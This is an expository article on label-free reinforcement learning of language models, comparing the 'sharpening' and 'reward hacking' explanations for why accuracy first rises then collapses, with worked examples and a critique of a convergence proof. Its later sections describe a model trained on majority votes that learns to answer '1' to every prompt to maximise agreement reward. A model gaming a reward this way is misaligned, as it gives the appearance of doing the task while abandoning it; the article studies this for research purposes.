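# Sharpening as an explanation of gains and collapse in unsupervised reinforcement learning of language models

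## How language models are trained without answer labels

Unsupervised reinforcement learning of language models is a family of training methods, mostly from 2025 and later, that do not need correct answers. The model generates several attempts at a problem. A program then computes a reward from some property of those attempts, usually how confident the model was or how well the attempts agree with one another, and reinforcement learning makes the highly rewarded attempts more probable. These methods are appealing because correct answers take experts time to produce, and for the hardest problems there may be nobody who can supply them. Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks usually rises at first, but with longer training it usually falls again, sometimes to zero. Researchers disagree about how to describe this failure.

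### Training with a known answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws the next token from that distribution. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can yield different responses. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. The *base model* is the policy before the training under discussion.

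Suppose a model is asked "How many positive whole numbers divide 36?" The correct answer is 9, because the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 12, 18 and 36. It is easy to get 10 by mistake, by listing the divisors in five pairs (1 and 36, 2 and 18, 3 and 12, 4 and 9, 6 and 6) and doubling, which counts 6 twice. The model writes six solutions, and their final answers are 9, 9, 10, 10, 10 and 8.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program extracts the final answer from each solution and compares it with the stored correct one. The *gold reward* is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, so here only the first two solutions earn 1. Training adjusts the model to raise the expected reward, which for a reward of 0 or 1 is the model's average accuracy. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "pass rate".

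Some algorithm has to turn those six numbers into changes in the model's parameters. Most work on training without labels uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced. The older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network of similar size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each response with the others in its group. The result is the response's *advantage*:

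Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In the example, the mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so each correct solution has an advantage of +1.41 and each wrong one −0.71. The update raises the probability of tokens in responses with positive advantages and lowers it for tokens in the other responses. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so a mistake partway through a solution that still ends in 9 also becomes more probable.

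The method also limits how much the policy can change in two ways. Clipping limits how far a single update can move the policy. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, keeps the policy close to a fixed reference model, usually the base model. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses per question, while later experiments without labels often use groups of 7 to 32.

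### Voting on the answer

Without the stored answer, the program still has the six solutions and the model's probability of producing each one. A reward computed from these alone is an *intrinsic reward*. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides intrinsic rewards into those based on agreement between samples and those based on the model's certainty. It distinguishes both from rewards that need no human labels but do have an outside check, such as running generated code against tests.

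The best-known agreement reward comes from test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, proposed. The program samples many responses to a prompt, extracts their final answers and takes the most common one as a *pseudo-label*, a stand-in for the missing correct answer. It then pays the *majority-vote reward*:

r(yᵢ) = 1 if the answer in yᵢ is the most common answer in the group, and 0 otherwise

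The rest of the update is ordinary GRPO. The next round samples from the updated model, so the votes, and possibly the pseudo-label, change during training. Zuo and colleagues drew 64 responses for each vote and trained on 32 of them. The winning answer needs more votes than any other but may have fewer than half, so the term "majority" is slightly loose, as Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*.

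"Test-time" means that Zuo and colleagues trained on the benchmark questions themselves, with the answers withheld. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba, on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for secondary-school students. Its accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Shafayat and colleagues independently developed the same reward, under the name Self-Rewarded Training, and applied it mainly to training sets separate from the benchmarks.

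In the divisor example, 10 wins the vote, so the three solutions that count 6 twice receive the reward and the two correct ones receive none. If one of those three had ended in 9 instead, the pseudo-label would have been 9, and the majority-vote reward would have matched the gold reward on every response.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways a majority vote can go wrong. The sample may be too small to reveal the model's most probable answer, or that answer may be false. Drawing more samples helps only with the first problem. With two possible answers and m votes, if each response is correct with probability ½ + γ, where γ is positive, the vote fails with probability at most e^(−2mγ²). At 70% accuracy per response and 64 votes, that is at most 0.6%. By symmetry, at 30% accuracy the vote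 picks the wrong answer at least 99.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues note that the two situations generally look alike without outside information, because a large majority is equally stable whether its answer is right or wrong.

### Rewarding certainty

The second family needs no votes. It starts from *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For the distribution p over the next token,

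H(p) = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose a solution has got as far as "so the total is", and only two tokens have any real chance of coming next. If each has probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33, at 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.06, and at complete certainty it is zero. The figures are the same whether the favoured token is 9 or 10.

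In May 2025 two groups proposed low entropy as the only reward: Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, and Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. In the version that Prabhudesai and colleagues use, a response of T tokens earns

r(y) = −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ),

the negative of its average token entropy. Their argument for it is that a person sitting an exam has no feedback either and works until the answer feels secure; confidence does not guarantee correctness, but it is often the only signal there is. They also see an advantage in scope. A vote requires short answers that a program can compare, so it cannot score a long free-form response, whereas every response has an entropy.

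A more direct choice is the probability of the whole response, the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

r(y) = π(y | x) = Πₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than 1, so longer responses tend to score lower. Twenty tokens with probability 0.9 each give 0.12, and forty give 0.015. Taking the logarithm and dividing by T, the number of tokens, removes this effect of length, and both responses then score −0.105. This averaged version is known in the literature, somewhat confusingly, as "trajectory-level entropy".

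Zhao and colleagues use a third measure, *self-certainty*, in a method they call Intuitor. It is the average KL divergence from the uniform distribution U, which gives every token in the vocabulary V the same probability, to the model's own distribution:

r(y) = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/(T·|V|)) Σₜ Σᵥ log(|V| · pₜ(v))

Here |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The training is otherwise standard GRPO, with self-certainty scores replacing the gold rewards. Self-certainty and entropy usually move in opposite directions, but on different scales. In a vocabulary of four tokens, if one has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, entropy is 0.17 and self-certainty is 2.08. If the three small probabilities fall to 0.001 each, entropy drops to 0.02, close to its minimum, while self-certainty rises to 3.80. Self-certainty has no maximum because it keeps growing as the unlikely tokens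 become less likely.

These differences apparently matter little in one respect. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that token entropy, averaged log-probability and self-certainty all lower the policy's entropy when used as rewards, though two of the three proofs assume a much simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for every choice. Entropy also fell in the paper's experiments.

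### One set of samples, three rewards

The table lists the six solutions to the divisor problem and the GRPO advantage each would receive under each reward. The entropies are invented for illustration.

| Solution | Final answer | Advantage, gold reward | Advantage, majority vote | Average token entropy | Advantage, negative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 (correct) | +1.41 | −1.00 | 0.20 | +0.88 |
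| B | 9 (correct) | +1.41 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.88 |
| C | 10 | −0.71 | +1.00 | 0.30 | +0.29 |
| D | 10 | −0.71 | +1.00 | 0.40 | −0.29 |
| E | 10 | −0.71 | +1.00 | 0.60 | −1.46 |
| F | 8 | −0.71 | −1.00 | 0.10 | +1.46 |

The majority vote gives the same reward to all solutions with the same answer. The entropy reward depends on the model's uncertainty at each token of a solution, so here it promotes one correct solution and demotes the other. It gives the highest reward to F, whose answer no other solution shares, though with different entropies it might have rewarded A and B most. Training with either reward teaches the model something true about divisors only if the quantity rewarded, agreement or certainty, correlates with correctness on this problem.

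The two families also behave differently as training proceeds. Once all six solutions agree, each has a majority-vote reward of 1 and an advantage of 0, so the prompt affects the update only through the KL penalty. Entropies almost never tie, so their advantages stay nonzero. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, small differences in entropy count as much as large ones, and dividing every entropy in the table by ten would leave the last column unchanged. Training can therefore keep pushing the model towards certainty long after it has become nearly certain.

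Solutions can agree on an answer without having low entropy. If six solutions all end in 10 but differ in wording throughout, their token entropy may be high even though their vote is unanimous.

### Measuring the result

Whether a model has improved depends partly on how many attempts it gets. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. The usual way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*: draw n responses, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

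pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k responses contains only wrong ones. A benchmark score is the average over all problems. For the six divisor solutions n is 6 and c is 2, so pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, is 0.33. Pass@3 is 1 − 4/20, or 0.80, and pass@5 is 1, because there are only four wrong solutions to choose from. Chen and colleagues suggest reading pass@k as the score of the best of k responses when an oracle does the picking.

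*Maj@k* replaces the oracle with a vote and measures the accuracy of the most common answer among k samples. On the divisor problem maj@6 is 0%, because 10 is the most common answer. The same six solutions score 33%, 80% or 0%, depending on the measure. The measures differ only because the model's answers vary. If it always gave the same answer, all three would be 100% when that answer was 9 and 0% when it was 10. A method that reduces variety can therefore raise pass@1 while leaving pass@k unchanged or lowering it.

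### The rise and the fall

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on self-certainty. Accuracy rose early and was 73.43% at step 30, then fell to zero by step 80, while average self-certainty kept rising from 55.03 to 61.54. He et al. saw a rise and then a fall with majority voting and with four certainty rewards. In nearly every configuration they tried, changing the training settings affected only the timing of the fall.

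The later phase, in which the intrinsic reward stays high or rises while true accuracy falls steeply, is called *collapse*. One account holds that this kind of training only sharpens the policy, moving probability towards responses that the base model already rated highly. A collapsed model would then be overconfident, giving those responses far more probability than their accuracy justifies. The rival account is that collapse is reward hacking, which in the narrow sense means that the model has learned some behaviour that earns the reward without doing the mathematics. If a collapsed model answers 10 to the divisor problem, it may be repeating its earlier miscount with no remaining uncertainty, which would be sharpening, or it may have learned to answer 10 to any problem, which would be reward hacking.

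## The sharpening account: training concentrates probability on favoured answers

Training a model on its own samples adds no outside facts, so it is not obvious why accuracy should rise. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offered an explanation several months before the experiments with voting and entropy rewards. It starts from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that self-training cannot create information that the model did not already contain. The paper proposes that training makes existing information easier to reach. A model may assign a good response a higher probability than any alternative and still seldom produce it, because a vast number of worse responses share the remaining probability. Someone could search for the good response each time a question comes up, but training does the search once, in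 advance, so that the model produces good responses more often without it.

### Easy to score, hard to find

The probability of a given response is quick to compute, but finding the most probable response would require comparing a number of candidates that grows exponentially with response length. Huang and colleagues show that this search is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

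Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each position, is the usual shortcut for finding the most probable response, but it can produce a less probable one. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. Opening A has probability 0.6 and then splits evenly between three continuations, so each complete response has probability 0.2. Opening B has probability 0.4 and only one continuation. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a response of probability 0.2, although the response that starts with B has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding is certain to find the most probable response only if that response has a probability above one half.

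Huang and colleagues define *sharpening* as any process that tilts the base model towards responses with a higher *self-reward*, a score computed from the base model alone. A fully sharpened model returns

argmax_y r_self(y | x),

the response with the highest self-reward. For most of their theory the self-reward is the log-probability of the whole response, r_self(y | x) = log π_base(y | x). They call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives the most probable response a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts.

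This definition does not include correctness, so a model can sharpen perfectly and still get worse. The "sharpening mechanism" is the separate, empirical claim that the responses with the highest self-reward are also the best ones.

### What reinforcement learning does with such a reward

The standard objective is the expected reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy:

E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

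The policy that maximises it has a known formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* back into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π equals π*.

With the log-probability of the base model as the reward and the base model as the reference, the formula reduces to

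π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β).

Training raises every response's probability to the same power and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the ranking never changes. If β is 1, the power is 2, and three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 move to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If β is 0.1, the power is 11, and the leading response's probability rises to 0.996. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) and *PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both use this link between training and the power distribution to build methods that target that distribution directly.

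The answer that sharpening favours can depend on the self-reward. Huang and colleagues treat majority voting as an approximation to a self-reward equal to the total probability of all responses with the same final answer. Suppose a model solves the divisor problem from the previous section in one standard way that ends in 9, with probability 0.3, and in seven clumsy ways that end in 10, with probability 0.1 each. The most probable response ends in 9, but the most probable answer is 10, with a total probability of 0.7. Log-probability sharpening would therefore lead this model to the correct answer, 9, while majority voting would lead it to 10. The claim that training amplifies what the model already favours is incomplete unless it specifies whether this means the most probable response or the most probable answer.

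### Coverage

An algorithm that learns from samples can sharpen only towards responses that turn up among them. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of

1 / π_base(y*(x) | x),

where y*(x) is the most probable response. If that response has a probability of 1% on every prompt, the coefficient is 100, and it takes 100 draws on average to see it once. They prove that, for some classes of models, any method that only draws samples from the base model and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient.

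For long solutions the coefficient can be very large. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about one in 1.4 billion. The paper therefore also analyses a looser goal, in which a response counts if its log-probability is close enough to the maximum. This goal needs much less coverage.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes need fewer samples than fine-tuning on filtered responses, which relies on passive sampling. If the algorithm includes a bonus for trying unfamiliar responses, the number of samples it needs may no longer depend on coverage, and for one simplified class of models the reduction is exponential. The target is still the response that the base model rates highest, and good coverage in this sense does not make that response correct.

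### Selecting responses without training

The cleanest evidence for the sharpening mechanism comes from experiments that do not change the model's parameters. Huang and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, drawing up to 50 responses to each question and keeping the one with the highest log-probability. They tested seven general-purpose models on school arithmetic, competition mathematics, logical deduction and university-level science questions, and one specialised model on a number puzzle.

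Best-of-N selection beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task. Its results against greedy decoding were mixed, though each general-purpose model improved on at least one task and at least one model improved on each task. Most of the benefit came within the first 10 or 20 samples.

They also compared the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect responses. In every combination, the correct ones tended to be more likely. For any log-probability threshold, the share of correct responses above it was at least as large as the share of incorrect ones. This holds for the distributions as a whole, but the most likely response is still wrong on many individual questions.

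Selecting responses by log-probability sometimes gave worse results as N grew. One cause was that a weak model's probabilities were poor indicators of correctness. The other was the bias towards short responses, which can omit the reasoning that helps a model answer correctly. Dividing the log-probability by length, or taking a majority vote, generally gave larger gains.

These experiments do not train the model, so the gains cannot come from newly learned behaviour. To test whether training can produce the same benefit, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on their own most probable responses. Accuracy rose in all four combinations they tried, by 1.8% to 19.2% over greedy decoding. They chose combinations where selection had already worked well and reported the best checkpoint of each run, so the figures would not show a later decline.

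Later work supports the broad idea of sharpening more than the exact formula. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, fine-tuned models to match the power distribution much more faithfully than existing sampling methods do. The gains were noisy and appeared only for certain models and tasks. They conclude that such methods help by extracting sequences that the base model already considers likely, and that matching the distribution has little value. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) compared sharpening at inference time with sharpening by reinforcement learning, using models with three billion parameters. Sharpening at inference time could compete with reinforcement learning on a task reward, but it was highly unstable as a training objective.

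### Repeated rounds of majority voting

Huang et al. compute their self-reward from the base model and keep it fixed, whereas in majority-vote training each round affects the next vote. He et al. worked out what this feedback does for a single prompt.

Let p be the total probability of all responses that end in the majority answer. Because the reward is either 1 or 0, the factor e^(r/β) takes only two values, e^(1/β) and 1. He and colleagues apply the formula for the optimal policy with the current policy as the reference. After one exact update, the majority answer has probability

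p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β), so the odds grow exponentially however small they start.

All responses with the majority answer grow by the same factor, and all other responses shrink by the same factor. If the rounds continue without end and the majority answer stays the same, the policy approaches

π_∞(y | x) = π_base(y | x) / p₀ if y ends in the initial majority answer, and 0 otherwise,

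where p₀ is the majority answer's probability under the base model. One could produce the same distribution without any training, by sampling from the base model and throwing away every response that ends in a different answer. He and colleagues call the limit deterministic. That is true of the final answer, but the text leading up to it can still vary as much as it did among the base model's responses with that answer.

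This example uses β = 1 and a base model that assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to three answers to the divisor problem. In one version, the correct answer, 9, has probability 0.40 and 10 has probability 0.35. In the other version, 10 has probability 0.40 and 9 has probability 0.35.

| Exact updates | Probability of the majority answer | Accuracy if the majority answer is 9 | Accuracy if the majority answer is 10 |
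|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 64% | 21% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 83% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 93% | 4% |

The expected reward and the entropy of the answers are the same in both versions at every step, so the votes remain as alike as they were at the start. But the gap between the two models grows from five percentage points to almost ninety after three rounds.

Other papers reach the same conclusion in different ways. A proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states that majority-vote training drives the probability of the initially most likely response to 1. The paper uses this to explain why performance collapses when the model's prior beliefs are wrong. *Co-RL* (2026) analyses the case of two possible answers, including the randomness of the vote, and shows that if the probability of the correct answer starts below one half, it keeps falling towards zero on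 average. *PowerFlow* describes majority voting as an extreme form of sharpening.

### Whether the assumptions are enough

In their theorem, He and colleagues assume that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every step. They conclude that this probability converges to 1 geometrically, at rate e^(−1/β). At β = 1, the probability left for all other answers would shrink to 37% of its previous value in each round.

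The stated assumptions do not imply this, because a probability can rise at every step and still converge to a value well below 1. For example, the sequence 0.40, 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on, in which each increase is half the previous one, satisfies both assumptions and converges to 0.5.

The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition. It describes a real update as covering a fraction η of the distance from the current probability to the exact optimum, and it assumes that η never falls below some positive minimum. This does rule out the counterexample. The rate is another matter, because e^(−1/β) applies only if η is 1, so that every update reaches its optimum. In general, once the majority answer is close to certainty, each step multiplies the remaining probability by

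1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)).

With β = 1 and η = 0.1, each step multiplies the remaining probability by about 0.94, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 35 steps. With exact updates, it takes between two and three steps.

Even exact updates reach the stated rate only in the limit. In the table, the probability of the other answers falls from 0.60 to 0.36 in the first round, a factor of 0.59. The next two factors are 0.47 and 0.41, and only later do they approach 0.37. One inequality in the proof points the wrong way for this reason, since it treats the final, fastest rate as a bound on all the earlier ones. The repair is easy. The majority's probability never drops below p₀, so each step multiplies the remaining probability by at most

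1 − η_min · (e^(1/β) − 1)p₀ / (1 + (e^(1/β) − 1)p₀),

where η_min is the smallest value that η can take. This is below 1, so convergence to certainty is still geometric, only slower. He and colleagues kept the original assumption and the inequality in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026.

The formula for the limiting policy also needs a further condition, because the two assumptions constrain only the total probability of the majority answer, not how it is divided among individual solutions. Exact updates preserve these proportions, but ordinary gradient steps may not, so a model could converge on the majority answer while shifting probability towards solutions that were rare in the base model.

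The gains compound in the derivation because the reference policy moves along with the model. A KL penalty tied permanently to the base model would stop the process at the first optimum, 0.64 in the example, for as long as the majority answer stayed the same. The difference hardly matters when the penalty is weak. At β = 0.04, the first optimum already leaves the other answers a combined probability of about two in 100 billion.

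He and colleagues tested their assumptions by training separately on each of four problems from MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer never changed. Its probability was between 7% and 15% at the first step, rose at each of the next nine steps, and reached between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. The probability moved in the predicted direction, but more slowly than exact updates would usually move it. On one problem, the total probability of all other answers fell from 8.9% to 0.2% over the last 30 steps, which means it was multiplied by about 0.88 at each step. Exact updates would be that slow only if β were close to 8, and in practice β is usually well below 1.

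A stable majority is also much easier to obtain with 1,024 samples than with the 8 used in ordinary training. If two answers have probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, a majority vote among seven samples picks the less likely one 39% of the time. On average, the updates still favour the leading answer, as the *Co-RL* analysis shows, but a run of early votes against it could make the other answer more likely.

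Finally, the theorem treats each prompt as if it had its own policy, but in a real model all prompts share the same parameters. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, estimate that at practical batch sizes a prompt's own contribution to the update accounts for less than 1% of the change in its output. The assumption that the majority's probability rises at every step is therefore much safer when training on one problem than on thousands.

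### Beyond majority voting

He et al. argue that nearly all intrinsic rewards sharpen in the same way, but they only sketch a proof of this. The sketch relies on a property they call reward-confidence monotonicity, which means that a more probable response always earns a higher reward. A reward equal to the raw probability of the response has this property by definition.

Averaged log-probability does not always give the more likely response a higher reward, although He and colleagues include it in their sketch. A response of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of 0.12, while a response of 40 tokens, each with probability 0.94, has a total probability of 0.08. The second response is less likely but earns the higher reward because its tokens are more probable on average. Token entropy fails too, because two responses that differ only in their last token have the same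 entropy at every position and so earn the same reward, even if one is a hundred times more likely. He and colleagues exclude self-certainty from the sketch and say that it needs separate analysis.

The theory is firm for majority voting on an isolated prompt and for log-probabilities from a fixed base model. For the other certainty rewards, the proofs in *No Free Lunch* establish only that entropy falls, not which responses the probability concentrates on.

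### Twenty-five problems, one at a time

If training only amplifies a model's existing preferences, a model trained on a single problem should usually keep its original answer. He et al. tested this on 25 problems drawn at random from MATH500, with a separate training run for each. They used the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with 100 passes over the problem and 8 samples per pass. The reward was averaged log-probability, so the experiment bears on the general account but does not test the majority-vote theorem.

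Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct on 3 of the 25 problems. Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The model became more confident on all 25, whether its answer was right or wrong.

The exceptions fit the account better than they might seem to, because in all three cases the result depended on which responses earned the highest reward, and greedy decoding was an imperfect guide to that. On the two problems that training corrected, the highest-reward sample was usually correct even while greedy decoding still gave a wrong answer. Greedy decoding had missed a solution that the model already rated highly, much as it missed opening B in the earlier example. On the problem that went wrong, the highest-reward sample alternated between correct and incorrect solutions.

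Still, the experiment is small, and with 3 changes in 25, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The problems that the model answered correctly at the start are weak evidence, since training on correct labels would also have kept those answers. The stronger evidence comes from problems that began wrong and stayed wrong. A run on one problem cannot show how training on some problems changes the answers to others, an effect that He and colleagues also observed.

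### Collapse as misplaced confidence

According to the sharpening account, the early gains and the later collapse both occur because training raises the probability of the model's favoured answer, whether or not that answer is correct. He et al. argue that training helps where the base model's confidence correlates with correctness and fails where it does not. On this account, accuracy can start to fall without any change in the training process, and without the model discovering a way to exploit the reward.

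A model can become badly overconfident while its accuracy is still improving. In the worked example, suppose the majority answer starts at a probability of 0.40 on every problem and is correct on 60% of them, with the runner-up correct on the rest. The base model is then underconfident in its majority answers. One exact update raises its confidence to 64%, which is about right. After three updates in total, its confidence is 93%, but those answers are still correct only 60% of the time. Over the same three updates, average accuracy rises from 38% to 57%.

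Accuracy falls only if the wrong favourites gain probability after the correct ones have little left to gain. Suppose that on half the problems the favourite is correct and starts at 0.80, while on the other half it is wrong and starts at 0.30, with the correct answer just behind at 0.28. Average accuracy begins at 54% and rises to 55% after one exact update because the correct favourites gain probability. It then drops to 53% and 51% on its way to 50%, as the correct answers on the other half of the problems lose probability to the wrong favourites.

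If the favourites never change, however, accuracy on the training problems ends at the share of problems whose initial majority answer was correct, which is the accuracy of a large majority vote by the base model. Because wrong answers can take over only where they were already ahead, this kind of sharpening cannot bring accuracy close to zero unless the base model's favourites were wrong on almost every problem.

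Some runs go far below that floor. He and colleagues sampled 8 responses to each of 1,024 prompts, computed the majority-vote rewards once, and used them for 1,024 updates. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum of 1, and accuracy on three separate competition benchmarks dropped to zero. They present this as confirmation that training can reach the predicted optimum. However, the theorem covers only the prompts used in training, so it does not predict zero accuracy on other problems. To explain so large a fall, the sharpening account needs a further claim, either that training changes which answers the model favours or that growing certainty on some problems makes it less accurate on others.

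## The reward-hacking account, and whether it excludes overconfidence

Shafayat and colleagues argue that a model trained on its own votes can stop solving problems altogether and learn to make its answers agree instead, which they call reward hacking. The main evidence for this rival account is a training run that ended in collapse. Their case rests on the course of the run, what the model wrote after it collapsed, and a short argument about which policies earn the highest reward.

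### From matching gold rewards to a constant answer

In this run, Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 competition problems. They also trained the model on 12,000 MATH problems and on 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. Each step covered 16 problems, with 32 responses to each. The algorithm, a close relative of GRPO, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other 31. For comparison, they trained the same model with gold rewards, then tested both versions on three sets of competition problems that neither had trained on.

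Early in training, the choice of reward made little difference. On MATH and the old AIME papers, training on votes reached about the same peak accuracy as training on correct answers. On DAPO, accuracy rose at a similar pace under both rewards until the model trained on votes peaked between steps 400 and 600, at about three quarters of the accuracy that training on correct answers eventually reached. On all three training sets, the peak accuracy of the model trained on votes was roughly double that of the base model.

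After the peak on DAPO, accuracy fell steeply, while the model trained on gold rewards kept improving. At about the same point, the majority-vote reward and the average per-token KL divergence from the base model both jumped. The decline began during the first pass through DAPO, which takes about 1,087 steps at 16 problems per step, so repeated exposure to the same problems cannot explain it. On MATH, accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes, or over 1,500 steps. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, but it stayed stable on MATH and gave mixed results on the AIME exams.

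By step 1,200, the model responded to every prompt with a few unrelated tokens and a boxed 1. One test problem was to count the positive perfect squares below 2,023 that are divisible by 5. The base model began a sensible derivation that would have led to the correct answer, 8. The collapsed model wrote "espionage" and the answer 1. Another problem was to compute an alternating sum of cubes that equals 3,159. The base model attempted it by writing a program and wrongly answered 4,046, while the collapsed model again answered 1.

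Sharpening by majority vote can occur with only a small increase in KL divergence from the base model. In the limit derived in the previous section, training keeps only the base model's responses that end in the majority answer, and the divergence over a whole response is log(1/p₀). If the majority answer started with a probability p₀ of 10%, this is 2.3, or less than 0.01 per token for a response of 300 tokens. A model that also converged on a single wording would diverge further, by about 0.1 per token if the base model gave each of those tokens a probability of 0.9. But the text before the boxed 1 was close to random, so the collapsed model had not converged on a single wording. The jump in KL divergence therefore probably reflects something other than concentration on responses that the base model already favoured.

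### Why a constant answer earns full reward

Shafayat and colleagues attribute the boxed 1 to a reward that measures only agreement. If a model gives the same answer to every prompt, its responses always agree, and each earns the maximum reward of 1. They therefore expect long training to end this way, especially when a fixed answer is easier to learn than the mathematics.

In symbols, let p_a(x) be the total probability of all responses to prompt x that end in answer a. With enough samples per vote, the expected majority-vote reward on x is

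max_a p_a(x),

the probability of the model's most common answer. This reaches its maximum of 1 whenever a single answer has all the probability, and it makes no difference which answer that is.

The argument shows that a constant answer is one optimal policy, but there are many others. The 2024 AIME set has 30 problems, and every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so there are 10⁹⁰ ways to assign one answer to each problem. A model that always followed any one of these assignments would earn the full reward. Only one assignment is entirely correct, and only 1,000 give every problem the same answer. Optimality alone therefore cannot explain why training on DAPO ended at one of the constant policies.

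When trained on the 30 AIME problems themselves, the model reached a different optimum. For nearly every problem it settled on a single answer, but its accuracy stayed high, so the answers must have differed between problems. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the size of the training set explains the difference. On a small set, training reinforces whatever reasoning led to the majority answer on each problem, and once the votes are unanimous the reward provides no further training signal. A large set keeps supplying new problems on which the model's answers still vary. The model can get the full reward on those problems immediately by always answering 1, whereas learning to solve them takes longer.

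This is a conjecture about how training generalises, and it does not follow from the form of the reward. It is plausible because Wilson, Huang and Huang estimate that changes in a model's output on one prompt come mostly from training on other prompts. An answer that wins votes on some prompts could easily gain probability on others. Once it gains enough to win there too, the reward reinforces it on all of them.

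The KL penalty also complicates the claim that a constant answer is optimal. Suppose a model keeps only those of the base model's responses that end in a certain answer, to which the base model gave probability q. Its reward is 1, its divergence from the base model is log(1/q), and the objective comes to

1 − β log(1/q).

This is highest when q is as large as possible, so the best policy gives the base model's most probable answer to each prompt. A fully sharpened model therefore scores higher on the penalised objective than one that always answers 1. But with the coefficient of 0.001 that Shafayat and colleagues used, the difference is very small. An answer that started with a probability of 0.4 scores 0.999, and one that started at one in a million scores 0.986. Training could therefore end at the lower-scoring policy if it is easier to reach. Neither the reward nor the penalty explains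 the random words before the answer, since the vote ignores them and the penalty slightly discourages them.

### Broad and narrow reward hacking

Whether this failure deserves the name "reward hacking" depends on the definition. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a formal one. Let J₁(π) be the average reward that a policy π earns under one reward function, and J₂(π) its average under another. The two functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

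J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the proxy (the reward used in training) and J₂ is the true objective, then moving from π to π′ increases J₁ but decreases J₂. One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A reward for cleaning the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

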